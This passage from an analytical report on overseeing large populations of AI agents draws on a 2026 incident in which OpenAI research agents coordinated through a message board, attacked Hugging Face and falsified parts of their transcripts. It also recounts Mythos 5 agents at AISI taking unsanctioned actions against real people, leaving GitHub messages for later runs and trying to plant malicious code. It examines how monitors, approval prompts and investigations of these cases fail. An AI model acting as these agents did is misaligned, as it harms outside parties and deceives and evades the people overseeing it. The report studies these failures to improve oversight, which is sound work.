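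The transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the board, but they are not a random sample of the population. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the attack, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. It later provided 1,196 that mentioned the board. Wijk and colleagues tested the final collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for their authors. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The investigation is therefore a reliable guide to which agents took part, but it provides little information about the vast majority that did not.

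The interpretation of the transcripts is less certain. Many were millions of tokens long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of them did not make clear that another agent had disguised a malicious code change. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

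These weaknesses affect the counts of motives more than the number of messages, the published keys and the handover of notes, which are matters of record. The counts of motives depend on an AI analyst's reading of terse and sometimes cryptic reasoning, and an analyst that sympathised with the agents might have overcounted altruism and undercounted deceit.

The most serious gap is that Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away, so they could not repeat the test with solvable tasks, without the board, or with a clear way to contact a person. Any of these experiments would have helped separate the possible causes.

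### Mythos 5 agents that helped later runs

Later that month, agents also coordinated without permission at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

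Mythos 5 agents also coordinated across runs that AISI meant to be separate. One left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to use the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts and files, much as the successor at OpenAI benefited from the founder's notes.

The coordination was much simpler than at OpenAI. AISI does not describe a coordinator, assignments or vetoes, and it does not say how many agents took part. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything to reach GitHub. But they left messages for others on a public site that AISI did not control, so ending an agent's run did not remove its messages.

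As at OpenAI, difficult tasks seem to have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events and that it is unclear when the agents understood they were affecting real people.

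The case shows that OpenAI's research model is not the only model whose agents coordinate without permission. It helps less in settling the dispute about causes, because Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work with subagents. If Anthropic confirmed or denied this, researchers could more easily judge whether agents need such training to start helping one another without permission.

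## What it takes to oversee a large population of agents

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July 2026, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI reports that its staff had seen parts of the activity much earlier. One team noticed agents using a message board around 26 May, and security staff linked a board to ExploitGym on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

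### Five tasks and how fast they grow

To oversee a population, people have to know which agents exist and who they act for, review what the agents do, notice patterns across them, settle their disputes and be able to stop them.

Keeping track of agents is easy if software records each one's name, principal and task when it starts, because the number of records grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Identifying agents afterwards is much harder. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same login details for the package store, so nobody could tell from a login which agent had written a message. Delegation adds to the problem. If an agent starts five subagents and each of them starts five more, one person's request produces 31 agents, and 30 of them take their instructions from another agent.

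The amount an overseer has to read depends on the total length of the transcripts, so it grows with both the number of agents and how long each one runs.

Patterns across agents could in principle involve any combination of them, and the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board could form about 287 million groups of three. But agents can coordinate only through something they can all reach, so an overseer can watch the shared files and channels instead of checking every group. The work then grows with the number of messages and changes. This approach fails if the overseer doesn't know about a channel, or if one person controls agents that never need to talk to each other. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that examine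 each agent separately fail against this kind of attack.

The number of disputes can grow fastest. Suppose any two agents in contact have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dispute each day, and a person needs half an hour to settle each one.

| Population | Pairs in contact | Disputes per day | Hours of work per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, all in contact | 45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 agents, all in contact | 4,950 | 5 | 2.5 |
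| 1,000 agents, all in contact | 499,500 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 agents in separate groups of 10 | 4,500 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

If 1,000 agents are all in contact with one another, 31 people would have to work full time to settle their disputes. If the operator splits the same agents into separate groups, one person working only mornings can settle the disputes.

Stopping agents should take one command, however many there are, but the operator has to know everywhere they are running and what they have left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. Six days later they found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent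 or task.

### What it cost to read 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues' investigation is the best available measure of how much work it takes to understand a large group of agents. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, most of them fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their AI analysts used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. That excludes salaries and the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed in some depth.

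People could not have read all the transcripts. If the average transcript was a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words per minute would need 50 hours for each one and more than 30 working years for all of them. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens per minute. At that rate, AI analysts could in principle read the same text in just over three minutes.

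But the AI analysts also gave the investigators more than a thousand pages to read, often hard to follow and without the most important findings highlighted. At three minutes per page, a thousand pages take 50 hours, about a third of the working time of three people over six eight-hour days. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full collection, each for a different kind of behaviour, and had little time to read the latest results from three of them. Two of those three covered large joint projects and team structures, which matter more in a population than in a single agent.

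One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A later search found 96 transcripts with falsified parts but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that founded the board. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Better prompts helped somewhat.

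Sol's own part in the incident is a more awkward problem. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of Sol lying to them, but they note that reading about agents colluding might have made it more inclined to collude. An analyst from another model family would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run an open-weight model itself. The investigators checked Sol's claims against short excerpts where they could, but many excerpts made little sense without context.

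Investigating 20,000 agents in the same way would cost $6 million, at $300 each. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, because a monitor can read each transcript once as the agent produces it instead of searching it twelve times. Monitoring also has to be much faster, since this investigation began more than two weeks after the attack ended.

### How people supervise several agents

Most of the recent data on human supervision comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which a classifier checks commands instead, the default on most plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also from Anthropic, reports that users approve 97%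 of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The technology blog Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the classifier's rate did not fall. Fatigue can explain the testers' decline, but even fresh testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

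Human approval would add little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and if people caught 13.6% of those, they would stop about 16 more. The test covered individual commands, so it does not measure how well people or classifiers notice several agents working together. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of agents that don't stop to ask.

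People seem to use more judgement when they review a whole plan. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Many of the rejected plans may be unwelcome rather than dangerous, but the figure suggests that users at least read the plans. An operator might therefore get better decisions by asking for approval less often and at points where the answer matters more.

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Inside Anthropic, the number of interventions per session fell to 3.3. The blog presents this as a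 sign that the models had improved, but engineers would also have intervened less if they were paying less attention.

The number of agents one person can follow depends on how much attention each needs. One person can follow at most four agents that each need 15 minutes of attention per hour, or twelve that each need five. In practice the limit is lower, because several agents may need help at once. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when necessary. Kai goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

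Better tools can increase the number of agents a person can run at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents an interface that helps programmers plan, separate, record, watch and prioritise the work of several coding agents. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used it ran more agents at once, completed more tasks and spent less effort keeping track, but they did not feel more in control. Some knew when an agent needed them but not how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code because the tool did the tracking they used to do themselves. A person may therefore be able to follow more agents but be less able to correct them.

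### People or AI as monitors

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Tom Davenport (2026) concludes that large swarms of agents should be illegal. He argues that agents need a human in the loop, which is possible only with "perhaps fewer than ten" of them, and that neither one person nor a group could keep track of everything more agents do. Davenport cites no measurement for this limit, but it is broadly consistent with Kai's three or four sessions. If ten people oversaw 10,000 agents, each agent would get 3.6 seconds of attention per hour.

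More staff would not solve the problem. A hundred people could follow ten agents each, but none of them would see a pattern spread across all 1,000. They would have to compare notes, which could involve up to 4,950 pairs of people.

OpenAI bases its case for AI monitors on what they would have done in July. The July test ran without some production safeguards, including a second model that reviews actions requiring special permission. OpenAI later tried this reviewer on transcripts from the incident, and in each transcript tested, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says the monitors it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

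Both claims are plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it already understood, and a new kind of misconduct is harder to recognise among millions of ordinary actions. The results also don't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise. If 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, it will raise 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 100 people. Ten people could keep up only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one action in 10,000.

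An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. After the alert of 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue. Under OpenAI's revised rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A warning more than a day ahead would have left ample time for this. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. This would help when staff are asleep or overwhelmed, though false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work.

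Some tests have to run without safeguards that block actions, so that the developer can see what a model can do. These tests can still have monitors that only read and raise an alarm. OpenAI is now extending such monitors to training and testing, where it had used them less than on its internal coding agents.

People can't follow thousands of agents, as Davenport says, but they can still oversee them if AI monitors do the reading and people make the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to stop a run. Making sure the monitors can be trusted is harder. Anderson recommends running them on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, in case a whole population goes wrong at once. This would have avoided the conflict of interest in using Sol. But models from different families still share many weaknesses. The panel of nine models, for example, was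 worth only two independent judges. Anderson also warns that adding another monitor during training won't solve the problem if training still rewards the bad behaviour.

### Rules for the world the agents share

Besides monitoring for agents that misbehave, an operator can change what agents gain by misbehaving. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and bring back a full catch. The captains who turned back learn that restraint costs them money, so fewer may turn back next time.

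Norms, reputation and law give people reasons to restrain themselves, and Bariach and Law argue that agents don't yet have comparable social constraints. They consider training safe agents essential but insufficient, because well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a group and will also meet poorly trained agents. They want developers to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

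The July incident partly supports them, because a package store that let agents leave messages for one another turned isolated agents into a group. But the great majority of OpenAI's agents never joined the board, so the environment does not explain everything. The fishing boats are also a better analogy for an open market than for one company's computers. A company can rewrite its agents' instructions or remove their access, which gives it more power over them than a harbourmaster has over a captain.

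Rules also need enforcement. If a captain gains 10 by ignoring the warning and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 50 to make turning back the better choice. Davenport quotes a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. The paper calls ease of monitoring "the single most critical factor" in whether such arrangements work. Better rules therefore reduce the need for monitoring but don't remove it.

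Rules are easiest to enforce when software can apply them without knowing what an agent intends. A queue that gives each job a numbered place removes the reason to flood a server, and a quota stops one agent from draining a reserve. Software could also alert a person when agents with different principals try to replace the same program. A person might then have settled the dispute between Anthropic's three agents with contradictory instructions before the sabotage began. These rules would not stop sellers from fixing prices, since they can do that while obeying every technical limit.

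Other rules depend on knowing who is responsible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* proposes standard identifiers for agents and registries of models, along with liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward good behaviour. An identifier that names an agent's principal would have helped Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos* that let a stranger approve the reset of its owner's email account. It would also let a court or an insurer work out whose agent had caused a loss, which would give the principal a reason to pay for oversight. But identifiers don't show whether an agent is doing anything wrong. The agents on OpenAI's board attacked Hugging Face even though they usually used consistent names.

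Reputation is harder to apply to agents than to people. It deters cheating only if the cheater expects to need others' trust later, and many agents stop existing when their task ends. It makes more sense to attach the reputation to the principal, who chooses the instructions and will still be there after the agent is gone. If an operator attached it to the model instead, one badly instructed copy would damage the reputation of thousands of others.

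### Reports, group tests and limits on size

Giving agents a way to report problems to a person is probably the easiest remedy. In the July incident, a handful of agents thought of alerting a human, but none did. If only three had thought of it, and each had a reporting tool and an independent 50% chance of using it, the probability of at least one report would have been 87.5%. Although a large population usually makes oversight harder, it helps here because a single honest agent can expose the rest.

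The calculation assumes that the agents decide independently, but copies that persuade one another to attack may also persuade one another not to report it. Agents would need instructions that make reporting part of the job, since agents that had no way to report didn't look for one. False reports should be manageable, since 20,000 agents that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making one on a given day would send staff about 20 a day.

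Developers could catch some problems earlier by testing groups of agents, which Anderson found that they rarely do. Such tests are expensive when the failure is uncommon. If one population in 100 goes wrong, a developer that runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests, or 360,000 agents if each test uses 1,200. A more practical test would create conditions in which trouble is likely, such as impossible tasks and a shared store of files, and check whether the agents start to organise. Such a test can show that a danger exists, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety under conditions that the developer did not think of.

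Davenport's proposed ban on large swarms would prevent some harm, but it would also have prohibited OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents shared one goal and one principal. The number of agents is a poor measure of the danger, because a thousand agents in separate groups of ten produce fewer disputes than a hundred that can all reach one another. It would be better to limit how many agents can write to the same place.

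Even that limit would depend on the operator knowing what its agents can reach. OpenAI meant the 1,200 agents to work alone, so it did not consider them a swarm. A regulator that relied on the company's declared design would have found nothing to prohibit. Inspectors would have to test whether supposedly separate agents can leave messages for one another, and repeat the test whenever the operator adds a service that the agents share.
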